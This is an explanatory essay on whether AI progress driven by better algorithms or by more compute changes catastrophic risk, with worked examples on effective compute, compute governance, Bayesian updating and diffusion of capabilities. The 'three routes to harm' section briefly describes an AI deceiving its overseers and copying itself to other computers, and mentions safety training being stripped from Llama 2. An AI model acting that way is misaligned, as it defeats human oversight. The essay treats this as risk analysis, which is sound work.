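# AI progress from better algorithms or from more computing power, and what each means for AI risk

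## What it means for AI progress to come from efficiency or from computing power

AI systems improve mainly because developers use more computing power to build them and find methods and data that get more out of each unit of that power. Someone who only uses a finished model cannot tell which of the two made it better, but the difference may matter to anyone trying to judge how dangerous AI is becoming.

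Suppose forecasters expect two laboratories to reach some capability in 2030, such as running a long cyberattack without human help, and both reach it in 2028. The first bought ten times as many chips as anyone had foreseen. The second found a method that needs a tenth of the computing power. The two results are equally surprising, but someone worried about catastrophe could reasonably react to them differently, and it is not obvious which is worse. Few rivals can afford to copy the first laboratory, but it now owns an enormous stock of chips on which to run the model or train its successor. Rivals who learn the second laboratory's method can follow with a tenth of the computing power once needed, and the laboratory itself can apply the method to every chip it already has.

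### Training, running and measuring a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers adjust the parameters until the function predicts a body of text well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Compute is the computing operations used in training or inference, and it is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The law article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, a chip's FLOP per second would be the car's speed.

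Generating one answer from a model takes far less compute than training it did. But a popular model has hundreds of millions of users, and over time running it (inference) can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload. A cluster bought for training can therefore also run a great many copies of the trained model.

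Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, in this second stage.

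Researchers measure the first stage by pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. To calculate it, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then average the results. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss (here, 4).

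Loss falls in a regular way as training runs grow, and the formulas that describe the fall go by the name of scaling laws. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. With the constants renamed, it reads:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors from using a finite model and finite data. They shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

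Loss is a good guide to pretraining but only a partial guide to what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Models such as o3 also use more compute at inference, reasoning at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of inference compute arrived within the same few months, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

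### Effective compute

To put methods and machines on one scale, researchers use effective compute:

E = A × C

C is the compute that a training run actually used. A is an efficiency factor, set to 1 for some older reference method. E is the compute that the older method would have needed for the same result. Under the test Ho and colleagues give for A, an algorithm is twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute.

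The factor can be read off a graph with training compute along the bottom and loss up the side. Each method traces a falling curve, and the better method's curve lies further to the left. With invented figures:

- Old method: loss 2.4 at 10²² FLOP, loss 2.2 at 10²³ FLOP.
- New method: loss 2.2 at 10²² FLOP.

The old method reaches a loss of 2.2 with 10²³ FLOP, and the new method reaches the same loss with 10²² FLOP. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 10²³ / 10²² = 10, so a run of 10²² FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 10 × 10²² = 10²³ FLOP.

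On the same two curves, a developer who keeps using 10²² FLOP gets a loss of 2.2 with the new method, down from 2.4 with the old one. A better method therefore lets developers reach existing capabilities with less compute, or get better capabilities from the same amount. The size of each benefit depends on who adopts the method and how much compute they have.

Because A and C multiply, a tenfold rise in either has the same effect on E. The two laboratories in the example reach the same E, one by raising C and the other by raising A. This makes E convenient for forecasting capability, but E does not measure how many others could repeat the result or how many chips are available afterwards.

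The distance between the two curves, with compute on a logarithmic scale, often changes with the size of the run, and in those cases one value of A doesn't hold at every size. The research group Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and by 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. A compute-equivalent gain therefore needs to be stated with the scale it applies to. Estimates of how fast A grows are also very uncertain, though most put the growth at several-fold a year.

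### Methods, chips and budgets

Talk of AI "getting cheaper" tends to run several developments together. Compute is itself a product of price and spending, so the formula can be opened up one step further:

E = A × (FLOP per dollar) × (dollars spent)

Better methods and better data raise A. This is usually called "algorithmic progress", which Epoch AI considers something of a misnomer because much of the improvement probably comes from cleaner, better chosen or artificially generated training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, likewise found in small training runs that data had contributed more than model design. Cheaper chips raise the middle term for everyone who can buy them, while larger budgets raise the last term only for whoever spends the money.

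Growth in the computing power used for AI has come mostly from higher spending. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. At those rates, compute grew about sixteenfold every two years, and better-value chips accounted for at most a doubling. The remaining factor of about eight came from buying and running more chips.

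Cheaper chips usually count as compute-driven progress because they raise C and leave A unchanged. But they don't fit neatly in that category, because they also lower the price of a given capability for many actors at once, as a new method does. Unlike a new method, they are physical goods that somebody has to manufacture and ship, as with a large cluster.

The line between A and C is blurred in other ways too. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a laboratory with more chips can also find improvements faster. Some of the most valuable methods barely raise A, but C could not have grown without them. Patel and Han point out that very large training runs tend to break down because the calculations become unstable or memory runs out, and that much research on model design has gone into making such runs possible.

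Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a large one, can make efficiency gains look larger than they are. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the earlier model BERT with 3% of its training compute. That is about a thirtyfold gain only when the count excludes the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have existed.

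A case from November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell the two sources of progress apart. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses these figures to calculate that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The change could have come from efficiency (A), computing power (C) or both. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, the evaluation group that published the calculation, who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the general speed-up in AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years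 to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using chips that were already available. If so, both factors rose together, and the loss curve alone cannot show how much each contributed.

### Why chips are easier to govern than methods

Much of the interest in the distinction comes from compute governance, the idea of tracking or limiting AI development through chips, data centres or the size of training runs. Sastry and colleagues, who wrote the standard case for it, compare the inputs to AI on four properties and rate the finished model as well:

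| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable (others can be kept from using it) | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Chips score high on every criterion because they are physical objects. A cluster of 20,000 leading AI chips of the 2023 generation draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power connection. Inspectors can count the chips and look up their speed. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip running one customer's calculation can't run another's at the same time. A few companies also dominate the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, the Taiwanese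 manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors.

Unlike computing hardware, a method can fit in a few pages of text or a few hundred lines of code, and once it is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Researchers also carry methods in their heads, and free societies rightly limit how far a state may control where they work or what they discuss. Companies can keep methods secret for a while, and Sastry and colleagues expected the leading laboratories to become more guarded about their algorithms.

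The contrast also has limits on the hardware side. A satellite picture of a data centre does not reveal what its owner is computing, and training spread over many smaller sites would be harder to spot. Even progress that comes purely from more compute produces a model that can leak (last column of the table), because the model is a file. A thief who copies it needs only a small fraction of the compute used in training to run it.

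Efficiency gains also weaken compute governance, because a capability that once required a giant cluster can then be achieved with a modest one. Sastry and colleagues add that the most capable models at any given time may still need the largest clusters, as long as greater scale keeps improving performance.

### Three routes to harm

"Catastrophe" covers several different events, and the source of progress could bear on each of them differently.

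One risk is misuse by many actors. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* includes help with chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks among the dangers of more capable models. This risk depends on how many people can get hold of a dangerous capability, including people whom no company would accept as customers. Safeguards inside a model offer little protection once its parameters are public. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single processor. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that, soon after the best models can help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves.

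Loss of control is a danger from the AI system itself. A capable model might pursue goals its developers did not intend, deceive the people overseeing it or copy itself to other computers. Sastry and colleagues note that this could happen before any public release, and that a model used inside the company that built it may have easier access to private code and its own parameters. The number of actors matters less for this risk, since one careless developer could be enough to cause it. The risk depends more on how capable the most advanced systems become and how long their developers have to test and understand each one before the next arrives.

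The third route is concentration of power. A government or company far ahead of everyone else in AI could use it for surveillance and repression, or to make itself impossible to remove. This danger depends on the size of the leader's advantage, and a large stock of chips adds to that advantage because it determines how many copies of a model the leader can run. Controls on compute can make the danger worse. Sastry and colleagues warn that central authority over large clusters would itself concentrate power, which officials could abuse and large companies could try to capture.

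## How the source of a surprise should change a risk estimate

An estimate of AI risk is an average over several ways the future might go. Progress may keep to its expected pace or speed up for one reason or another, and the danger may differ from case to case. The overall estimate adds up the risk in each possible world, weighted by how probable that world is:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(world) × P(catastrophe | world)

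The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the probability of a catastrophe if that world is the real one. The following table applies the formula to three worlds, using numbers invented only to illustrate the reasoning.

| World | Probability | Risk in that world | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress as expected | 0.6 | 8% | 4.8% |
| Faster, through compute | 0.2 | 12% | 2.4% |
| Faster, through efficiency | 0.2 | 18% | 3.6% |
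| All worlds | 1.0 | | 10.8% |

Before any news, the forecaster's estimate is 10.8%. Suppose the forecaster then learns that progress is faster than expected, but not why. This rules out the first world and leaves the other two equally likely, so the estimate rises to 15%, the average of 12% and 18%. Learning the source then raises the estimate to 18% if the cause was efficiency, or lowers it to 12% if it was compute.

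Learning that the fast progress came from compute lowers the estimate from 15% to 12%, which is reassuring to someone who already knew that progress was fast. But 12% is still above the original 10.8%, so a forecaster who learns both facts at once should become more worried, though less than if the cause had been efficiency.

### Conservation of expected evidence

The possible later estimates in this example average out to the earlier ones. With equal weights, 18% and 12% average to 15%. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, 8% and 15% average to 10.8%. The same holds for any hypothesis H and any evidence E that may or may not turn up:

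P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)
P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The first line splits the cases where H is true into those with the evidence and those without it. The second rewrites each part using the definition of conditional probability. The left side is the present estimate, and the right side is the average of the two possible later estimates. Statisticians call this the law of total expectation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named it "conservation of expected evidence" in an essay with that title.

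Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. Anyone following a single trial heard only one of these arguments, and the fault showed only when the two were compared.

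Arguments about AI progress can go wrong in the same way. A commentator can respond to a cheaper training method by warning that rivals will copy it, and to a giant cluster by warning about the chips its owner now holds. Either argument may be sound. But a forecaster who has already raised the risk estimate from 10.8% to 15% on hearing that progress was faster cannot consistently plan to raise it again whichever source was responsible. If learning that the source was efficiency would raise the estimate above 15%, learning that it was compute has to lower it below 15%. If both would raise it, 15% was too low, and the forecaster should raise the estimate before finding out the source.

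Yudkowsky notes that this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. A forecaster can likewise write down a risk estimate for each possible source of a surprise before learning which one caused it.

The rule applies to the average of the later estimates, so a forecaster can still predict which way the next change will probably go. The philosopher Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagines someone who thinks it 80% likely that a future model will be frighteningly capable, and who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Once they learn which is true, there is an 80% chance that the estimate will rise by 8 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32.

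The size of the change therefore depends on how surprising the source is. Suppose the risks are still 12% for compute and 18% for efficiency, but 90% of unexpectedly fast progress comes from efficiency. The estimate after learning only that progress was faster than expected is then 17.4%. Learning that efficiency was the cause raises it by only 0.6 percentage points, while learning that compute was the cause lowers it by 5.4.

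Estimating the risk in each possible world separately can also show that the overall estimate was wrong. Carlsmith once put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures implied a risk of only about 8% in a world where such systems existed. Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than that when facing them, and concluded that 5% had been too low. Similarly, if the forecaster in the example imagines the efficiency world in detail and its risk seems to be 40% rather than 18%, the overall estimate should already be 15.2%.

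### When the date is the same

The figures of 12% and 18% combine two effects of faster progress. Capability arrives earlier, which leaves less time for safety research, legislation and better defences. It also arrives under different conditions, such as a different number of developers or stock of chips. The source of the surprise could be linked to either effect.

Suppose that only the date matters. The risk is 10% if the capability arrives one year early and 20% if it arrives three years early. Suppose also that 80% of compute surprises are of the one-year kind and 80% of efficiency surprises are of the three-year kind. The risk after a compute surprise is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%, and after an efficiency surprise it is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%. These are the same figures as in the table, although the source makes no difference of its own. Once the forecaster knows the date,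 learning the source changes nothing:

P(catastrophe | date, source) = P(catastrophe | date)

To judge whether the source matters in itself, we therefore have to compare cases where the same capability arrives at the same time, like the two laboratories that both reached theirs in 2028.

If capability depends only on effective compute, any difference between those worlds must come from something other than the new model's power. Under that assumption, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses estimates based on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. These estimates imply that a tenfold rise in either efficiency or compute raises the index score by about 15 points. The paper adds that the two effects can differ if methods improve faster at large scale than at small scale, and that telling them apart would take efficiency estimates at several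 scales.

Even if the two models are equally capable, how much danger they pose remains very uncertain. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra asks what would follow if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries and robotics by 2028. On one view, AI then improves itself to far beyond human level within months, and soon afterwards produces technology that would have taken people centuries. On a slower view, AI must first automate the physical production of chips and everything else it depends on, which takes years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly. Cotra thinks this disagreement explains much of the remaining dispute about extinction risk among people who expect powerful AI soon.

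The source of a surprise may help show which of these views is right. A large efficiency gain is some evidence that research on methods can still produce progress without new chips, which makes the fast view more plausible. A compute surprise is weaker evidence of that, but it also means more chips that automated researchers could use. People will worry more about the efficiency gain if they think ideas are the main limit on progress, and more about the chips if they think the limit is experiments.

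### Why the verdict can reverse

If the risk is instead 18% after a compute surprise and 12% after an efficiency surprise, the estimates before any news (10.8%) and after hearing only "faster" (15%) stay the same. Learning that the surprise came from compute then raises the estimate from 15% to 18%, and learning that it came from efficiency lowers it to 12%. Probability theory gives no reason to prefer either arrangement.

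The disagreement is easier to locate if we split the risk into the three routes to harm: misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. The figures here are again invented, and adding them up assumes that the routes do not overlap.

| Route to harm | Faster through compute | Faster through efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by many actors | 2% | 6% |
| Loss of control | 6% | 10% |
| Concentration of power | 4% | 2% |
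| Total | 12% | 18% |

Someone might accept the first and last rows but think that loss of control is more likely after a compute surprise, because the leader can run more copies and more experiments. If the two figures in the middle row are swapped, the overall risk is 16% for compute and 14% for efficiency. So two people can agree that efficiency triples the risk of misuse and halves the risk of concentrated power, but disagree about which source is worse overall.

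### When the source is uncertain

So far the forecaster has learned the source for certain. Suppose instead that an analyst studies the new model and names the right source 70% of the time, whichever it was. Since the two sources were equally likely beforehand, a report of "efficiency" makes efficiency 70% likely. Under the original figures, the estimates become:

- After a report of "efficiency": 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 12% = 16.2%
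- After a report of "compute": 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 18% = 13.8%

They still average 15%, as they must, but the gap between them has shrunk from 6 points to 2.4. In general, an analyst who is right with probability q leaves a gap of 6 × (2q − 1) points. If q is 50%, the report is no better than a coin toss and the gap disappears. So a large difference in danger between the two sources can have little practical effect if nobody can tell which one caused the surprise. Telling them apart is hard in practice. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of yearly efficiency growth that range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

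More fundamentally, algorithms and computing power may not be alternative sources of progress, because each may drive the other. The title of Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* states one link. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes the reverse link, in which methods whose advantage increases with scale, such as the transformer, become easier to notice as training runs grow. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer earlier, even a badly built version would clearly beat the older design at today's scale.

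The example therefore needs a fourth world, in which both sources speed up together. Suppose the worlds where only compute or only efficiency speeds up each have a probability of 0.1, with risks of 12% and 18% as before, and the combined world has a probability of 0.2 and a risk of 20%. The estimate before any news is now 11.8%, and learning that progress is faster, but not why, raises it to 17.5%. Learning next that only efficiency sped up raises it slightly, to 18%, while learning that both sources did raises it to 20%, the highest estimate in this example.

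Sometimes there is no good answer to whether better algorithms or more computing power caused a surprise. If a method produces a large gain only on a cluster that did not exist a year earlier, the gain requires both the method and the cluster. No one could divide the credit between them, even with better records of what the laboratory did.

### What would make one source more dangerous

The risk implications of a surprise from better algorithms and one from more computing power differ according to how each source affects the spread of AI capabilities, how much oversight can cover and the pace of later progress. Which source caused the surprise is a separate question.

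People who worry more about efficiency gains than about added computing power usually argue first that lower costs let more actors reach a given capability. How much this adds to the risk depends on how quickly others learn the more efficient method. If a laboratory keeps the method secret for two years, its rivals are in much the same position during that time as if it had bought more chips. Even after the method becomes public, some rivals may lack the chips or skill to use it.

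The faster methods improve, the sooner they undermine compute governance. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so regulators would have to keep lowering the size of training run at which their rules apply. If a dangerous model needs a hundred times more compute than an unmonitored cluster can supply, the gap closes in a little over four years at the slowest rate and just over one year at the fastest. According to the paper, compute-based governance is probably infeasible in the extreme case where a single consumer graphics chip is enough.

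These projections assume that efficiency gains also help small developers. Forethought argues that if most of the gains have depended on large training runs, the compute needed for a given capability falls more slowly once a government caps the size of runs. A cap would then work better than earlier estimates implied, and there would be less need to restrict research on methods. A policy that tries to hold methods back while letting training runs grow would also be less likely to work, because larger runs would make the missing improvements more obvious.

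The effect on later progress is just as unsettled. If better methods help mainly at large scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests, limits on chips would slow the discovery of those methods as well as their use. A surprise increase in compute would then be a sign of further efficiency gains to come, making it more worrying than its immediate effect on capability would suggest. Forethought shows that the same finding can support opposite forecasts of progress if the stock of chips stops growing. Past progress at fixed compute looks slower than people had thought, which is a reason to expect slower progress in future. But larger training runs may have opened up kinds of improvement that earlier researchers could not have found, in which case past progress at fixed compute is a poor guide to future progress.

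### Whether such risks can carry numbers

A reader could reasonably doubt that anyone can tell a 12% risk of catastrophe from an 18% one. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and the conditional risks are judgements about situations that have never occurred. Carlsmith quotes the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million and later called even that too high. Thorstad also doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound at present, and Carlsmith suspects that this doubt matters more to the disagreement than the number does.

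Part of this reasoning holds even without specific risk values. If faster progress is more dangerous when it comes from efficiency than from compute, the risk estimate after learning only that progress was faster must lie between the estimates for the two sources. Learning that the source was efficiency must therefore raise the estimate, and learning that it was compute must lower it. A rough ratio of the two risks is enough to estimate the proportional change. If the sources are equally likely and efficiency is one and a half times as dangerous, the estimate rises by a fifth for efficiency and falls by a fifth for compute, whether it started at 15% or one in a million.

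The ordering can also hold when the ranges are very wide. A forecaster might put the compute risk anywhere from 2% to 30% and the efficiency risk anywhere from 3% to 45%. Much of that width may come from a shared unknown that raises or lowers both risks together, such as how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Efficiency could then be the more dangerous source no matter how that unknown turns out.

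Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, gives a version of the rule that needs no exact probabilities. A person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may later hold. In his example, a weather forecaster announces one evening that there is a 50% chance of rain, although the forecasting procedure will bring that below 20% by morning whatever the overnight data show. The evening forecast is defective, and would be just as defective if the forecaster used only words such as "likely" and "unlikely". Someone makes the same mistake if they are mildly concerned about fast AI progress but would be very alarmed on learning its source, whichever it was.

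This principle needs a restriction on which later opinions count. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would distort his judgement, and he was right not to adopt in advance the opinions he would hold while listening. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) therefore describes van Fraassen's original principle as one about learning, or more generally about favourable changes of opinion. Carlsmith makes a similar exception for people who fear flying, who know they will think a crash more likely once they are on board and should not raise their estimate beforehand. Likewise, a forecaster who expects to panic at headlines about a giant data centre has no reason to raise today's risk estimate because of that panic.

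An ordering is also less useful when efficiency and compute raise different risks. If efficiency makes misuse more likely and compute makes concentrated power more likely, deciding which is worse overall requires at least a rough estimate of how large each danger is. Decisions with serious downsides also require such an estimate. An ordering can help somewhat when a government is choosing whether to spend its next million on monitoring chips or on defences against widely available AI, but a government deciding whether to halt large training runs also has to judge how big the risk is.

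## Economic models of who gains when training gets cheaper

A more efficient training method helps every developer who learns it, including the one already in front. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple economic model of what follows from that. It relates a model's performance to the cost of training it:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

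Here, i is the developer's investment in dollars. The function f_h turns dollars into computing operations, and f_a turns operations into performance p. Chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the same investment buys better performance every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The model treats both causes of that fall alike, although only changes in f_a are efficiency-driven progress.

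### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training has two benefits in this model. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets better performance from the budget it already has (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues consider three developers as training becomes more efficient: a heavy spender that aims to lead the field, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. A model gains some capability X once its performance crosses a threshold, which at first no developer can afford to reach. As efficiency improves, the heavy spender reaches it first, then the company, and eventually the individual or small group. But by the time the company has X, the same improvements may have given the heavy spender a more dangerous capability, Y.

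New capabilities should therefore appear first among large investors and then spread, even if those investors never release a model. Some dangerous tools are exceptions because they are small and specialised. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3.

The two effects come from earlier work on data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) examined the expectation that AI systems that learn from less data would let small firms catch up with data-rich ones, and found it only partly right. If everyone has the same algorithms, an improvement leaves the ranking of firms unchanged, and in some markets the firm with the best product gets nearly all the customers. Large firms can also earn more from the same improvement,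 since a 5% rise in user engagement is worth more to a company with more users. An improvement can even increase concentration if it lets only one or two firms make a product, such as a self-driving car, that is good enough to sell.

### A leader with a hundredfold advantage

Suppose a leading developer has 100 times as much compute as a follower. Both budgets and the price of chips stay fixed, and both developers learn every new method immediately. If efficiency triples every year, their effective compute changes as follows, with the follower's current amount set to 1.

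| Years from now | Follower | Leader | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100× |
| 1 | 3 | 300 | 100× |
| 2 | 9 | 900 | 100× |
| 4.2 | 100 | 10,000 | 100× |

The follower matches today's leader after about 4.2 years. For a compute ratio R and yearly efficiency growth g, the wait is:

T = ln R / ln g

If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs 2 years to match what the leader can do now. The leader keeps its 100× advantage in effective compute throughout, because better methods multiply both sides' compute equally. Faster efficiency growth shortens the delay but does not change that ratio.

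The same arithmetic gives different results for the two kinds of surprise. Suppose efficiency is growing threefold a year and the leader's effective compute suddenly jumps tenfold. The leader has either bought ten times as many chips or found a method with a compute-equivalent gain of ten that everyone learns immediately.

| | Leader buys ten times the chips | Everyone learns a tenfold better method |
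|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage afterwards | 1,000× | 100× |
| Years until the follower matches the leader's new level | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Years until the follower matches the leader's old level | 4.2 | 2.1 |

The leader is equally capable in both cases, but the follower reaches the new capability about two years sooner after the efficiency surprise than after the chip purchase. The efficiency surprise also lets the follower reach the leader's earlier capabilities two years sooner, while the chip purchase doesn't change those dates. On these assumptions, efficiency adds more to the risk of misuse by many actors, and chips do more to widen the leader's advantage.

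### Secret methods, growing budgets and larger gains at scale

Developers do not share everything. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If the follower learns every method a year late, the leader's advantage in the example grows from 100× to 300×, and the follower's wait grows from 4.2 to 5.2 years.

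Keeping a single method secret achieves less. Suppose the leader hides the tenfold better method for two years while all other methods spread as usual. The follower still matches the leader's new level after 4.2 years, because it could not have caught up within two years anyway. The secret delays the follower only if it lasts longer than 4.2 years.

Methods spread between competitors. Chan reported in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had adopted a technique from its rival DeepSeek that reduces the computing power and memory needed to process text.

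In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much company-specific methods matter. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad benchmark, separating the effects of training compute, release date and developer. Progress shared across developers had the same effect over the period as 7.5 times more compute, and the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did. But the compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold, and scale accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, while company-specific methods mattered more for making small models good.

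These results suggest that leaders are ahead mainly because of their chips. Followers may still not have access to the best methods, since some developers of small models seem to know things that others do not. Part of those developers' advantage may come from other companies' models, because the estimate of a company's own methods includes any gain from distillation.

Training budgets also grow, and the leader's usually grows faster. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Suppose the leader in the example triples its compute every year while the follower's stays fixed. The follower still matches today's leader in 4.2 years. But after two years the leader's compute advantage reaches 900×, and the follower will need another 6.2 years to match what the leader can do by then. When the leader's compute grows faster,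 the follower therefore waits longer for each new capability, even though efficiency gains keep bringing older ones within its reach.

The lag also depends on the scale at which efficiency improves. If methods improve threefold a year at the leader's scale but only 1.5-fold at the follower's, which some controlled experiments make plausible, the follower needs 11.4 years to match today's leader. Meanwhile, the leader's advantage doubles every year. A forecaster who measured efficiency growth on the largest runs and applied it to small developers would expect dangerous capabilities to spread much sooner than they would.

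Pilz and colleagues also assume at first that developers have only the models they train. In practice, a follower can build on a model that the leader has released or that someone has stolen. Tucker and colleagues describe a similar case, where learning from one task carries over to another. They treat the carryover as adding a fixed quantity of data rather than multiplying it. Suppose the same applies to compute, and the leader starts with 100 units and the follower with 1. If a released model is worth 50 units to anyone who builds on it, the leader now has 150 units and the follower 51, so the leader's advantage falls from 100× to less than 3×.

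### Whether followers catch up anyway

A hundredfold advantage in effective compute may not make much practical difference. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will make the performance of large and small developers' models converge. In their scaling law, a hundredfold rise in effective compute roughly halves the reducible part of a model's loss. Suppose that part is 0.4 for the follower and 0.2 for a leader with 100 times the effective compute. If efficiency triples each year, both developers' effective compute grows about a hundredfold in 4.2 years, and the figures fall to 0.2 and 0.1. The leader still has 100 times the effective compute, but the gap in loss has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.1.

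In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the gap between leader and follower eventually closes even if the leader's spending grows 3.6-fold a year and the follower never spends more than $1,000. The gap first widens, peaking a little over three years after the budgets diverge, or after about ten years under an older scaling law. They call the period when the leader has a large advantage a "governance window". Trusted developers can use it to learn how to handle powerful models before everyone has them, but it also lets a small group accumulate power.

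The result depends on how one measures capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly. The two kinds of measure often describe the same skill. If the follower fails at 2% of tasks and the leader at 1%, the difference is one percentage point. When the rates fall to 0.2% and 0.1%, the difference shrinks to a tenth of a point, but the leader still completes twice as many tasks between failures, about 1,000 against 500.

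The right measure depends on the danger. A model that guides a novice through the key steps of making a weapon only needs to be good enough, and further improvement matters little. For this kind of misuse, Fogelson and colleagues expect developers on small fixed budgets to reach substantially the same capability in time. But there is no obvious upper limit on how many targets an attacker can hit at once, or how fast an attacker can move against an active defender, so those with more compute can stay ahead in such attacks.

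Neither paper gives reliable dates. A gap that shrinks toward zero in the long run can first widen for years, and capability gained through reinforcement learning may not follow formulas fitted to models that predict human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model applies to AI systems that learn from data they generate themselves.

### Why cheaper training can mean more chips

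Epoch AI argued that developers will buy more chips when training needs less compute, because cheaper AI attracts more customers and new uses, and a better method makes a very large training run more worthwhile. Many commentators expected developers to buy fewer chips in early 2025, after DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. They reasoned that developers could now do the same work with less hardware. Economists call the growth in demand that follows an efficiency gain a rebound effect. They call it the Jevons paradox when the effect is so strong that total consumption of the resource rises.

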